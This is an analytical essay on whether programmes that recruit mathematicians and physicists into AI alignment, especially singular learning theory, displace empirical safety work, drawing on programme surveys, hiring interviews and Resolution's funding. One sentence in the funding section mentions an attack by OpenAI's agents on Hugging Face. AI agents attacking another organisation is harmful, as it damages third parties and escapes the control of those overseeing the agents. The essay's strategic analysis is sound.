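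Adam Jermyn modelled the interiors of stars before he joined Anthropic's interpretability team, and he co-authored its 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders. Stellar physics gives a researcher practice in numerical work and rough approximation, but he would have had to learn the engineering of language models. He was writing about alignment before he took the job, so he too would probably have entered AI safety regardless of which theories were available.

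Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University. In 2020 he led the work that established scaling laws for language models. These are power laws, which physicists use routinely, but he had to learn how to measure them across many training runs. A year later he co-founded Anthropic. He came through machine learning in general, so a recruiting programme aimed at physicists would probably have made little difference.

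Kaplan's case also bears on *c*, the share of recruits who would otherwise build AI capabilities, which the earlier calculation set to zero. His scaling laws gave companies evidence that larger models would be better, and those companies have since spent enormous sums building them. A physicist with his abilities might well work on capabilities if nobody offered him a safety job, or while holding one. Whether a safety programme gains by recruiting such people depends heavily on how much of their work would stay on safety.

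None of the three needed a theory from his old field to enter interpretability. Physicists may find the move easier than pure mathematicians do, because they are used to fitting models to data. Their success therefore does not show that a geometer who has never run an experiment could make the same move without SLT.

### The physicists who went back

As evidence, these cases are skewed towards success. Riechers and Shai gave interviews because their first experiment worked. A physicist who spent six months applying her favourite theory to transformers, found nothing and went back to her department would not have founded an organisation or been invited onto a podcast. Even Shai and Riechers nearly stopped at the first objection.

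Most existing accounts come from people with a reason to make them appealing. Astera published Mahalingam's interview and funds Simplex, and the Manifund page was a funding request. The accounts may still be true, but founders who are raising money have little reason to mention colleagues who tried the same thing and gave up.

Gietelink Oldenziel contacted Murfet, Riechers and Shai, and helped bring all three into alignment. Nobody has published how many theorists he approached, so we can't tell how unusual this record is. If he approached only five, it is astonishing and AI safety should hire several more people like him, but it is ordinary if he approached five hundred.

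One of the few counts of people who tried this kind of research comes from a 2024 hackathon on computational mechanics that Simplex ran with two other organisations. Between 8 and 32 people took part, in eight teams of one to four. Their useful work included a project that found belief states in a different type of network, and a hand-built transformer that solved the three-bit process without representing beliefs in the usual linear way. Several participants said they wanted to continue, but Simplex did not report how many continued or how many were physicists.

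Failed attempts matter less if those who fail were not working on AI safety to begin with. Suppose twenty people spend a year trying to apply a theory from their old field, each using mentoring worth 0.1 years of ordinary experiments. Three succeed and eventually produce work worth five years of ordinary experiments each, and the other seventeen produce nothing and leave. If all twenty came from physics departments, AI safety gains the equivalent of 15 − 2 = 13 years of experiments. If the seventeen would otherwise have spent that year on empirical safety work, the net effect is 13 − 17 = −4, a loss of four years.

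## What training programmes for mathematicians and physicists show

Training programmes can help correct this bias towards success because their organisers know who was admitted, including people who later gave up. Several programmes now recruit mathematicians and physicists for alignment work. Some have published what their participants did next, though usually only for those who answered a survey.

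### A month of alignment for mathematicians

Iliad first ran its main course, the Intensive, in London in April 2026. Iliad chose 16 of 40 applicants for four weeks of full-time study, with a different topic each day. It looked mainly for mathematical expertise, which usually meant a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Iliad gave each student $5,000 for travel and housing ($80,000 in total) and provided teaching, office space and meals.

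Only one of the Intensive's 20 days was about SLT. According to the course materials Iliad published in May, that day covered the LLC and Watanabe's free energy formula. Other days covered debate, reinforcement learning, computational mechanics and data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Because the Intensive is a broad alignment course for mathematicians, even excellent results would be weak evidence that SLT itself attracts people.

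The first intake was also less selective than the case for recruiting geometers might suggest. An organiser told someone who had taken undergraduate calculus and probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that this background would probably have been enough in April, though the standard might change. Students at that level are far from being able to follow Watanabe's proofs, and many could probably learn to run experiments just as quickly.

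Around 20 people contributed to the materials, more than the number of students. Iliad can reuse most of their work if it runs the course again, which would make it easier to justify involving so many experts.

Iliad reported briefly that students in its April course on the whole liked and recommended it, but that the teaching was uneven and the choice of topics did not convince everyone. The course had only just ended, so it was too early to know what careers the students would choose.

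Iliad has expanded quickly since. It planned a second Intensive for June, and Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) lists four more between August and November, alternating between Berkeley and London. Iliad selects students for all four on "estimated mathematical strength" and has said that cohorts could grow to 30. With 16 to 30 students each, the six courses would train roughly 100 to 180 people in a year. Shallow Review counts only 10 to 50 full-time researchers in SLT and neighbouring work, so most of the students will have to work on something else, even if the day on SLT interested them.

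After the Intensive, Iliad offers a Fellowship, three months of research under a mentor. The organisers say in *Announcing*, the notice that launched both programmes, that doing very well in the Intensive can lead to a place. They want people who have, or could be doing, a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but they don't require the degree. Fellows in the autumn cohort receive $6,000 a month for travel and housing, or about $18,000 in all. On LessWrong, self embedded agent justified adding three Fellowship cohorts before the end of 2026 by arguing that little time remains before very powerful AI, so people should enter alignment as soon as possible. By that argument, the Fellowship is useful partly because it gets people to start earlier, even if they would have entered the field anyway.

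Iliad also runs an annual conference on mathematical alignment, first held in 2024. Iliad planned the 2026 meeting for more than 100 people over five days, with participants proposing and leading their own sessions. SLT is one of several listed topics. The conference probably does more to keep mathematicians in alignment than to bring them in, since few geometers outside the field would hear of it.

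### Academics from other fields

Principles of Intelligence has been recruiting experienced researchers for longer. Under its earlier name, PIBBSS, it paired doctoral students and postdocs with alignment researchers for three months. In summer 2023, 18 fellows shared 11 mentors (PIBBSS, 2024). One fellow, a specialist in army ants, looked for abilities that groups of AI models have and single models lack. Another, a law professor, worked out how liability rules could make AI developers pay for risks that nobody can insure.

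Some of the 2023 PIBBSS fellows joined AI safety organisations, and others taught university courses on AI safety or entered further programmes. PIBBSS thought the fellowship had led more people to change career than in the previous year. Organising it took the work of about one and a half full-time staff.

Of the 30 fellows in 2023 and 2024, at least two worked directly on SLT. One of them, Guillaume Corlouer, used models with only one or two parameters to test whether stochastic gradient descent behaves as the Bayesian theory predicts. Training matched the theory when it moved from regular regions to singular ones, but seemed to conflict with it when it got stuck in a singular region. These results are useful evidence about the gap between Watanabe's theorem and real training, and they don't entirely favour SLT.

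Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, joined in 2024. According to PIBBSS, he derived some of the smaller terms that the usual free energy formula leaves out, which bears on the objection that the formula's error may be large. He planned to keep working with developmental interpretability researchers and might supervise doctoral students in AI safety. PIBBSS thinks he might not otherwise have made the move, which is plausible because he already had an academic post. If he supervises students, he will also add to the supply of mentors.

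But most PIBBSS fellows came to alignment without SLT. Matthew Clarke, for example, moved from biomedical research to sparse autoencoders, and found that their features do not occur independently of one another. PIBBSS is therefore evidence that academics from distant fields will come if somebody invites them and gives them a mentor. It is much weaker evidence that they need a theory from their old subject.

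In the 2024 fellowship, eight of the nine mentors who answered said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again, and most considered the mentoring more useful than their typical work. If they are right, the net loss from mentoring, *m*, could be close to zero, or even negative, when the fellows are experienced. But mentors who volunteer are likely to enjoy it, and a student from the Intensive would need more help than a professor would.

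In early 2026 PIBBSS and Iliad tried a residency for mathematicians, theoretical physicists and theoretical computer scientists, mostly doctoral students and postdocs. It offered $6,000 to $15,000 for six weeks in London and a choice of 35 research directions (PIBBSS, *Research Residency 2026*, 2025). Each resident was to write a research proposal, and Iliad would help to find outside funding for another 6 to 24 months. The number of residents who got this funding would be an unusually clear measure of the residency's success. Within weeks, before most funders could have decided, Iliad announced the Intensive and the Fellowship as the residency's successors.

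### What the mainly empirical programmes report

MATS has far more alumni than either organisation. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those 72, 78% were working on alignment (49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently).

The low response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. The true share working on alignment would be 36% if none of the 85 did and 90% if all of them did. People who have left a field probably answer its surveys less often, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

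One respondent, about 1% of the total, said they worked on AI capabilities. Two other alumni also chose that category but answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of these three people were helping to train new models at Anthropic. The numbers are tiny, but they show that safety training can lead to capabilities work.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. Its results appear in an unsigned analysis of MATS data. In the analysis's table of outcomes for 106 respondents, about 95% work at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. If both figures are right, at least three quarters of respondents belong to both groups. The accompanying text gives the first figure as 50 to 80% or more. It also says that alumni mention learning skills less often than making connections, but the table lists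 32 mentions of skills and 24 of connections. The original survey may be sound, but these percentages are too uncertain to rely on until MATS explains them.

Neither survey reports outcomes by academic subject, so readers cannot use MATS's published figures to compare the outcomes of mathematicians and physicists with those of computer scientists. The 2024 analysis gives respondents' highest degrees (40% bachelor's, 40% master's and 20% doctorate) but not their subjects.

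ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the machine-learning engineering that empirical safety work needs. It selects participants mainly for their programming skill and how likely they are to go into AI safety. Of the 26 people who finished the course in June 2026, 12 had or were working towards doctorates, in fields that included particle physics, neuroscience and epidemiology. So some physicists are willing to learn engineering without a theory like singular learning theory to attract them.

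When that course ended, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months. ARENA reports that all six had received or accepted their offers before the course began, so the course did not get them the jobs, though it may have made them better at the work.

The cost of each job a course adds depends on how many participants would have found one anyway. At the end of an earlier course, in autumn 2024, ARENA reported that four of 33 participants had full-time safety roles. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given £245,895 for the course, which is about £7,450 per participant or £61,000 per job. If two of the four would have found such jobs anyway, the cost per additional job doubles to £123,000. The commenter asked what would have happened without the course, but the report has no data on this.

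### Whom each programme lets in

Programmes that want different people compete less for them, so their admission rules are indirect evidence about displacement.

| Programme | Applicants | Places or offers | Share admitted | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | 40 | 16 | 40% | Mathematical ability |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 571 | 30 | 5% | Programming, likelihood of entering safety |
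| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 | 5% | Research skill, machine-learning engineering |

For its empirical track, MATS gave each applicant a score of

0.50 · R + 0.35 · T + 0.15 · S,

where R is research skill, T is technical skill and S is soft skills such as communication. Mathematics makes up only a fifth of T, or 7% of the total. Machine-learning engineering makes up half of T. MATS also multiplied R by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the research they wanted to do.

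Suppose a geometer scores 9 out of 10 for research, 10 for mathematics, 3 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software and 7 for soft skills. Her research score drops to 5.4 because her field is distant, and her total is also 5.4. An engineer with 6 for research, 5 for mathematics, 8 for both machine-learning engineering and software, and 7 for soft skills gets a total of 6.6. MATS would prefer the engineer, which is sensible for a programme of experiments.

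One of the better arguments for a separate mathematical programme is that even if the geometer wanted to do empirical work, she might not get a place to train for it. Iliad would then displace less empirical work than her stated plans suggest. The argument is weaker for physicists who program well, and it leaves out MATS's own theory track. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* notes that people can apply to several tracks, so some applicants are willing to do either kind of work.

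ARENA also loses very little when a trainee chooses Iliad instead, because it has more than 500 other applicants. The loss would come later, if the trainee would otherwise have become an unusually good experimenter.

### Whether a broad course leads to experiments

Under the earlier assumptions, if a quarter of new entrants moved from SLT to experiments after a year, the average five-year contribution would rise from 2.5 units to 3. So it matters whether a course like the Intensive lets people who came for the mathematics find out that they would rather do something else.

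The curriculum would at least teach a geometer who had only read about singular learning theory what the alternatives are. On one day, students train small networks, rent processors and build a transformer's attention mechanism step by step. The day on mechanistic interpretability includes practical exercises and a discussion of the main criticisms of the field.

But a day or two of practice is little compared with the five weeks that ARENA's participants spent on such skills. On average, they rated their ability with PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks, at 4.3 out of 10 beforehand and 7.0 afterwards. They thought they would have needed almost ten weeks to learn the whole course alone. On Iliad's reinforcement-learning day, students could choose between proving theorems and doing ARENA's programming exercises. Someone who always chose the proofs could finish the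 Intensive better informed but still unable to run an experiment.

The most obvious next step, the Iliad Fellowship, also leads towards theory because it is in applied mathematics. A student who wanted to switch to empirical work would probably have to apply to ARENA or MATS and compete with people who had been programming for years. Iliad could make the switch easier by reserving a few places with empirical mentors, or by sending interested students on to ARENA.

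Shared meals may help participants as much as the curriculum does. Iliad, ARENA and PIBBSS have all run programmes at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that many safety researchers share. ARENA's participants repeatedly said that they learned most about the wider field over these meals. Iliad's June course was due to overlap with ARENA's for three weeks, so its mathematicians could have met many people who run experiments professionally.

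People can also move the other way. One MATS alumnus said that without the programme they would probably have spent more time learning to program. But they said they would also have done some agent foundations (a branch of alignment theory) later, so the two would have roughly cancelled out. Timaeus, the main SLT organisation, is a clearer case, because one of its founders listed starting it as an outcome of MATS, a mainly empirical programme.

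### Why the share of new entrants is still unknown

None of these programmes has measured *b*, the displaced share. If a survey found that 78 of 100 alumni work on alignment, the programme could have added eight people, if 70 of them would have done so anyway, or 68, if only ten would have.

The first case is a real possibility because people choose which programmes to apply to. ARENA advertises mainly where people already interested in AI safety will see it. Before the June 2026 course began, participants' average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them was 7.4 out of 10. Eight of the 26 came from safety work or fellowships. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of the alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that they were determined to do this kind of work.

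Another way to identify newcomers is to check whether fellows had already done an AI safety fellowship. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. About 15% of MATS fellows had done another AI safety fellowship first, as had 16% of PIBBSS fellows. The PIBBSS figure is 5 people out of 31 and could easily be half or double that by chance, so it doesn't settle whether PIBBSS, which seeks out people from other disciplines, takes a larger share of newcomers than MATS. Both figures are minimums for earlier involvement in the field, because people leave minor programmes off their profiles and can work on safety without doing a fellowship.

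Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were still in AI safety, but this was a quick personal judgement without a formal definition, and he describes it as only a rough indication. The estimate has the advantage of not depending on survey responses, but like the surveys, it has no comparison group.

Asking alumni what would have happened without a programme does not solve the problem. The founders of Timaeus told Manifund's donors that their agenda would not exist without them. In the MATS survey, a founder wrote that something like it would probably have come into existence, and that they had sped it up by more than a year. If this was the same person, they were probably trying to be honest both times, but people naturally answer differently when asking for money than when filling in a form. According to another response, two conferences on SLT probably would not have happened without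 MATS, yet MATS had also sped them up, both by less than six months and by more. Perhaps each answer was about a different conference, but an evaluator could not turn the response into a number either way.

### Two studies that would help

The most convincing study would compare applicants a programme barely admitted with applicants it barely rejected. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme.

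Researchers could compare MATS applicants just above and just below a cutoff score, but the difference between the groups might be too small to detect. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that in summer 2026 MATS used a score to choose the roughly 600 applicants who went on to the final stage. MATS made only about 120 offers, so most applicants above the cutoff did not get a place. Suppose one in ten of those just above it got in, and a place raised a person's chance of a safety career by 30 percentage points. The group just above the cutoff would then do only three points better than the group just below. With 200 people in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of five points.

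The final decisions are more promising. Each mentor's team ranked its applicants, made offers to the highest and put others on a waiting list. Researchers could compare the last person offered a place with the highest-ranked person on the waiting list who never got an offer. They would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who work on safety. MATS has about 100 mentors, so one or two cohorts might be enough.

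Iliad is too small for this, but it could admit the clearly strong applicants, reject the clearly unsuitable ones and draw lots among the rest. This would lower the quality of the intake only slightly, because the selectors cannot tell the remaining applicants apart. If each Intensive drew lots for ten places among twenty people, Iliad would have enough data after nine courses, or about a year and a half at its 2026 pace.

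Researchers would have to record what kind of work people did, not just whether they worked on safety. Here are invented results for a mathematical programme:

| Work two years later | Of 100 rejected | Of 100 admitted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLT or other theory | 5 | 40 | +35 |
| Empirical safety work | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Outside AI safety | 75 | 48 | −27 |

The programme has added 35 theorists and reduced the number of experimenters by eight, so *b* is 8/35, or 23%. If a year of theory is worth half a year of experiments, the gain is 17.5 − 8 = 9.5 years of experiments per year, before subtracting teaching and mentoring. Eight is the net loss, so if the course had also turned five outsiders into experimenters, it would have drawn 13 people away from experiments.

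Some rejected applicants apply again and others join another programme, which complicates the comparison. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026 had applied before. The study would therefore measure what a programme adds when the others exist, which is what a potential funder needs to know, but it would understate what all the programmes achieve together.

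It would also provide little evidence about the very best applicants, such as famous geometers, who are never near the admission line because every programme would accept them. Supporters of SLT care most about these people.

Programmes could ask applicants about their career plans before admission. Each applicant would estimate how likely they are, if rejected, to be doing empirical safety work, alignment theory, capabilities work or something else in two years. Applicants to Iliad already write about their career aspirations, so this would take them only another minute or two. The people choosing the students must not see the answers, because ARENA prefers applicants who are likely to go into safety, and anyone who wants a place there has a reason to exaggerate that likelihood.

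Even honest applicants may misjudge what they would do if rejected, but researchers can check the predictions against what rejected applicants did. If only 40% of those who gave themselves an 80% chance of doing empirical work went on to do it, researchers could halve the predictions of similar applicants who were accepted. This correction would be less reliable for a professor than for a student, because few rejected applicants would be comparable to a professor.

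Tracking what applicants go on to do need not be expensive. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes a 584-entry list of alumni publications, which MATS has already linked to application data. The same kind of publication search would work for rejected applicants, given their consent.

An outsider should do the analysis if possible. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, another training programme, commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research. Holton and Yagudin disclosed in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that Arb's directors had attended the camp and that its organisers could comment on the draft. In a field this small, a completely independent evaluator may be hard to find, so the programmes should agree on what to measure before anyone sees the results.

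## Competition for senior researchers, jobs and money

Mathematicians and experimenters who finish an alignment course both need an employer, a supervisor and funding. Theory groups can therefore reduce empirical work, even if all their recruits are new to AI safety, by taking supervisors or grants that empirical groups would have used. The two kinds of group also compete for computing power and access to the newest AI models, but there is better evidence about competition for people and money.

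### Whom employers wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. Each interview lasted between half an hour and two hours. MATS promised anonymity, so it published only a summary of the shared view.

The study sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly on an existing agenda and use each result to decide what to try next. Connectors create new agendas by linking theory to experiments. Amplifiers understand the research but are most useful as managers and communicators. MATS counted Nanda as an Iterator, and Christiano and Hubinger as Connectors.

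| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the big AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

One of the study's authors later gave a typical request as 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors, which means about 2–3% of the openings were for Connectors. A geometer who could not program would have struggled to get even those jobs, because most of the people MATS called Connectors could design and run experiments. Small organisations had usually formed around one Connector's idea and didn't want a second Connector. MATS also suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors.

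A mathematician who liked programming had much better prospects in 2024. MATS thought a capable person from outside AI safety might need six months or more to become a useful Iterator, which is short compared with the years it takes to learn algebraic geometry.

One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The criticism is fair and matters for SLT because Murfet and Hoogland helped to found an organisation rather than applying for jobs at an existing one. MATS said it had deliberately left founders out of the study.

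Another reader suspected that a field like interpretability, with perhaps a hundred researchers, had already used up its easiest problems. The same author replied that each agenda could probably absorb more than a hundred more Iterators if there were enough managers. If so, an additional Iterator would still contribute nearly as much as the average one, but only if somebody has time to supervise them.

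### The shortage of supervisors

MATS Research repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted all the interviews alone and wrote up his impressions without counting answers. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. It trains the junior researchers these organisations might hire, so it has an interest in the results. But its main finding is awkward for a training programme, which makes it more believable.

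The finding was that AI safety has plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with money to spare could not grow quickly, because a senior researcher can mentor only so many people well. They therefore hired people who needed hardly any supervision. A few large organisations had enough supervisors but strict limits on the number of staff.

Hiring mistakes could do these employers serious harm, so they relied mostly on recommendations from people they trusted. A strong reference from a known safety researcher counted for more than publications or interviews, while ordinary academic references counted for little because professors usually praise their students. This puts mathematicians at a disadvantage, since their best references come from other mathematicians. A geometer who does a fellowship with an alignment mentor could benefit more from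 the mentor's reference than from anything she learns.

Employers still mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over routine experiments. That could help theorists, but the study included only 23 interviews, some of them with funders and policy groups, so the majority may be only about ten people. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 study had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally done so but thought the three types were still useful. It added that the big companies now wanted Iterators with exceptional research taste, meaning the judgement to choose good problems.

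A mathematician who is excellent at judging which theorems are worth pursuing may have little sense of which alignment experiments are worth running. The forecast is therefore better for a mathematician who has already spent a year or two on alignment than for one who has just arrived from a geometry department.

### What a supervisor's time costs

The shortage also changes *m*, the work lost to mentoring one trainee. The earlier examples mostly set *m* at a tenth of a year of experiments, to cover the mentor's lost time. But if every supervisor is fully booked, taking on one trainee leaves another without a place, and *m* should be the work that other trainee would have done.

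Suppose a senior experimenter can supervise five trainees, each of whom produces work worth 0.4 a year. He gives one place to a geometer who wants to work on SLT, and the person he turns away leaves the field, so *m* is 0.4. If a year of SLT work is worth 0.5, the programme gains only 0.1 from a new entrant, and it breaks even when a tenth of its recruits are displaced researchers, compared with four tenths before.

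The loss to alignment research would be much smaller if Murfet supervised the geometer. He would probably not have trained experimenters anyway, so the main loss would be some of his own research. If supervising her takes a tenth of his year and his work is worth half as much as experiments, *m* is 0.05 and the break-even share is 0.45. SLT programmes should therefore supply their own mentors wherever they can.

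For a senior mathematician, *m* may even be negative. Suppose she needs help worth 0.3 in her first year, then supervises four people a year for four years. If each of the sixteen places adds work worth 0.2 after subtracting her own time, she adds 3.2 in total. She would first have to learn enough about alignment to give good advice, and she still might not be able to supervise the experiments that most of the waiting juniors want to do.

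By the same logic, experimental research loses a lot when a senior experimenter leaves. In the discussion of the 2024 study, MATS staff estimated that a manager makes room for five to ten more researchers and accounts for about half of what the team produces, and so is worth 2.5 to 5 of them. If a theory organisation hires such a manager and nobody replaces him, the loss is 2.5 to 5 researcher-years of experimental work each year, rather than the one subtracted in the earlier calculation. If theory is worth half as much as experiments, he would have to lead a theory team about twice as large to make up for the loss.

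### Whether employers know what the problem requires

All this takes employers' demand as a guide to what is useful. The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen disputed that in response to the 2024 study, whose title refers to the talent needs of technical AI safety. He argued that employers know whom they want to hire, but the field does not yet know how to turn effort into progress on alignment. If current plans are likely to fail, the field may be wrong to ask for more people to carry them out. He thought established research suffered from the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easiest to look instead of where the answer is likely to be.

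Benson-Tilsen wanted funders to support talented newcomers for several years while they worked on the hardest parts of the problem, with little evaluation, even if that took money from existing research.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the study described the jobs and grants that existed, not the ones that should exist. MATS changed the study's title. Kidd also said that MATS had supported several theorists, including Vanessa Kosoy, and doubted that a stipend would do much for a newcomer with no mentor and no way to test ideas. He suggested exploratory doctorates as an alternative. Benson-Tilsen had looked at one fellowship's list of supervisors. He knew something about a dozen or so of them, and thought only one or two of those would really support open-ended work.

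Another participant defended experiments, saying the most useful research often starts when somebody tries something simple and gets a surprising result. He asked how a theorist would find out whether a theory was true. Benson-Tilsen answered that human minds are the only minds that exist and that introspection is the best way to study them.

One participant suggested that developmental interpretability might eventually address a problem Benson-Tilsen cared about, how a mind reorganises its whole way of thinking. Benson-Tilsen asked whether it had produced any results on the core difficulties of alignment, and the participant did not know of any yet. So his objection is not an argument for SLT. Because he does not think language models are minds, he would probably say that most of Timaeus's experiments also examine what is easy to study rather than what matters.

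Benson-Tilsen is right that demand and value are different. The interviews are good evidence about whether a mathematician will find a job and what it costs to train her, but weak evidence about *s*, the value of her work. They still tell us something about *s*, because employers have seen which kinds of researcher finish useful projects.

Kidd encouraged anyone who disliked the lack of theory jobs to found organisations, publish agendas and lobby funders. Two years later, the founders of Resolution did much the same.

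### Resolution's hiring

When it launched in June 2026, Resolution aimed to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It initially hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million, and Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million. According to Resolution, $108 million of that is the base amount, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power.

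Only part of this money is for SLT. Resolution listed five areas of interest, ranging from game theory to the "personas" that language models adopt. One of the five is learning theory, which includes SLT among several topics. If Resolution divided the base equally among the five areas, learning theory would get about $22 million. That is far more than Timaeus's $2.5 million for 2025, though it would have to last for more than a year.

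By early August, Resolution had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten, and was looking for a chief operating officer. The number includes people who came from Timaeus and the Institute, so it overstates how many Resolution had recruited.

Resolution has since added a team for agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have beliefs, goals and a model of itself. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names its five members: himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. He thinks their research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing the race towards superintelligence matters more.

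*The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists research engineering jobs at Resolution with salaries from $141,000 to $930,000, depending on seniority and location. The lowest in-person salary is $236,000, while Timaeus advertised salaries of up to $140,000 in early 2025. A theory group paying eight people $140,000 each would need another $768,000 a year to match that $236,000.

Funders already find it hard to spend their money because too few experienced researchers are available to found new teams, and Resolution's founders admit they may worsen this shortage. The founders also regret that juniors may lose opportunities, since Resolution does not currently plan to train them. If someone who used to mentor three fellows a year stops after joining, the field loses three places a year, even though Resolution itself spends almost nothing on mentoring.

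That policy may already be softening. Gillen's team intends to hire experienced people first, then interns and junior researchers. According to Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* advertisement, senior members may supervise or mentor junior ones. Resolution has also asked for ideas about jobs like postdoctoral positions for younger researchers with their own agendas, though this is not a commitment to create them.

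### Whom Resolution takes people from

The founding team and the agent foundations team together have twelve named members.

| Background | People | What they would probably have done otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau | Alignment research and grant-making in government |
| Timaeus | Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden, Marco Cozzi | SLT at Timaeus |
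| Agent foundations | Gillen, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Hänni | Agent foundations elsewhere |

None of the twelve is a new entrant, and none clearly came from an empirical lab, so Resolution's first effect was to bring together people who already worked on alignment, mostly theorists. The gain from these twelve is how much more they achieve together than they would have apart. If each person's yearly work was worth half a year of experiments before, and each becomes a fifth more productive, the twelve together add the equivalent of 1.2 years of experiments each year.

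The loss to government is harder to measure. The Institute's alignment team had run the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* put the fund's total at more than £27 million in February 2026. Grants were typically £50,000 to £1 million, for work in fields such as game theory, cryptography and computational complexity. The money is still there, but someone else may have to judge the proposals, and senior researchers who can do that are scarce.

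The next hires matter more for the dispute about displacement. Resolution needs roughly 10 to 50 more people to grow from about 30 staff to between 40 and 80, and that many experienced alignment theorists would be hard to find. Other theory groups want them too. Resolution points out that Simplex and the Alignment Research Center are growing. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new non-profit whose founders include cryptographers, wants precise definitions of safety and mechanisms with provable guarantees. A complexity theorist who suits Resolution would probably suit RESI as well.

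Some of Resolution's hires will therefore have to come from empirical teams or from outside AI safety. Resolution invites experimenters and engineers who want more rigour. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution will run small experiments designed to reproduce obstacles it expects with superintelligent systems, and hopes the big companies will then try the successful methods on their own models. The critics' fears are most realistic for these hires, because people who can run such experiments could also work for an empirical lab. If the companies adopt the methods, however, better research may partly make up for the staff their safety teams lose.

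High pay makes it easier to hire people away from poorly paid safety groups, but also to attract well-paid engineers who have never worked on safety. A software engineer earning $400,000 who would have refused a job at Timaeus might accept one at Resolution. She would be new to AI safety, and the field might gain even more if she had been building AI capabilities.

Universities are the remaining source of senior researchers. In its philosophy advertisement, Resolution accepts doctorates in philosophy, psychology, mathematics and other subjects, and asks applicants without alignment experience to explain why they are changing direction. It is therefore willing to hire people new to the field if they are already good researchers. A professor's departure from a university does little harm to AI safety at first, but it may reduce the supply of students. If Murfet had left his university ten years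 earlier, some of the students who followed him into SLT might never have heard of it.

### Whether the money would have gone to experiments

Coefficient Giving also funds empirical work, including that of Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. The base of Resolution's grant is three times as large, so the same funder could in principle have made three more grants the size of Redwood's.

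Whether it would have done so depends on how short of money it was. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple want to give away most of their fortune as fast as they can, but it keeps growing. In late 2025 they had about $21 billion left, counting his personal wealth and their foundation, and had given away more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year.

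The full grant is about a quarter of that year's giving but less than 1% of what remained. A grant of this size would almost certainly have crowded out something else if Coefficient Giving had a fixed annual budget for AI safety, but it may have crowded out very little if Coefficient Giving spends more whenever it finds a good project. Resolution says that confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation, which fits a funder looking for large projects better than one rationing a budget. But this is the recipient's account, and it does not cover what else Coefficient Giving was considering.

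MATS's interviews support the same conclusion. If empirical organisations cannot find enough supervisors, another $108 million would not have produced $108 million worth of extra experiments. If employing a researcher for a year costs $500,000, including computing power, $108 million would pay for 216 years of theoretical work. That would be worth 108 years of experimental work if a year of theory is worth half a year of experiments.

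If Coefficient Giving would otherwise have spent half the money on empirical work, and empirical groups could have turned half of that into additional research, the loss is 54 years, which leaves Resolution with a net gain of 54. If all the money would have gone to empirical groups and they could have used all of it, the loss is 216 years, twice the 108 that Resolution adds. The gain and loss are equal if half the money would have become additional empirical research. The true share is probably lower, given the shortage of supervisors. The estimate covers only the money, so any supervisors whom Resolution hires away from empirical teams would add to the loss.

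Under the terms of the grant, Coefficient Giving can keep some or all of the extra $52 million and spend it elsewhere if Resolution does not find enough good people. The base funding also includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on to other alignment researchers and to shared services that the field relies on. That could help the smaller groups whose staff Resolution may attract, although those groups would then depend on a competitor for part of their funding.

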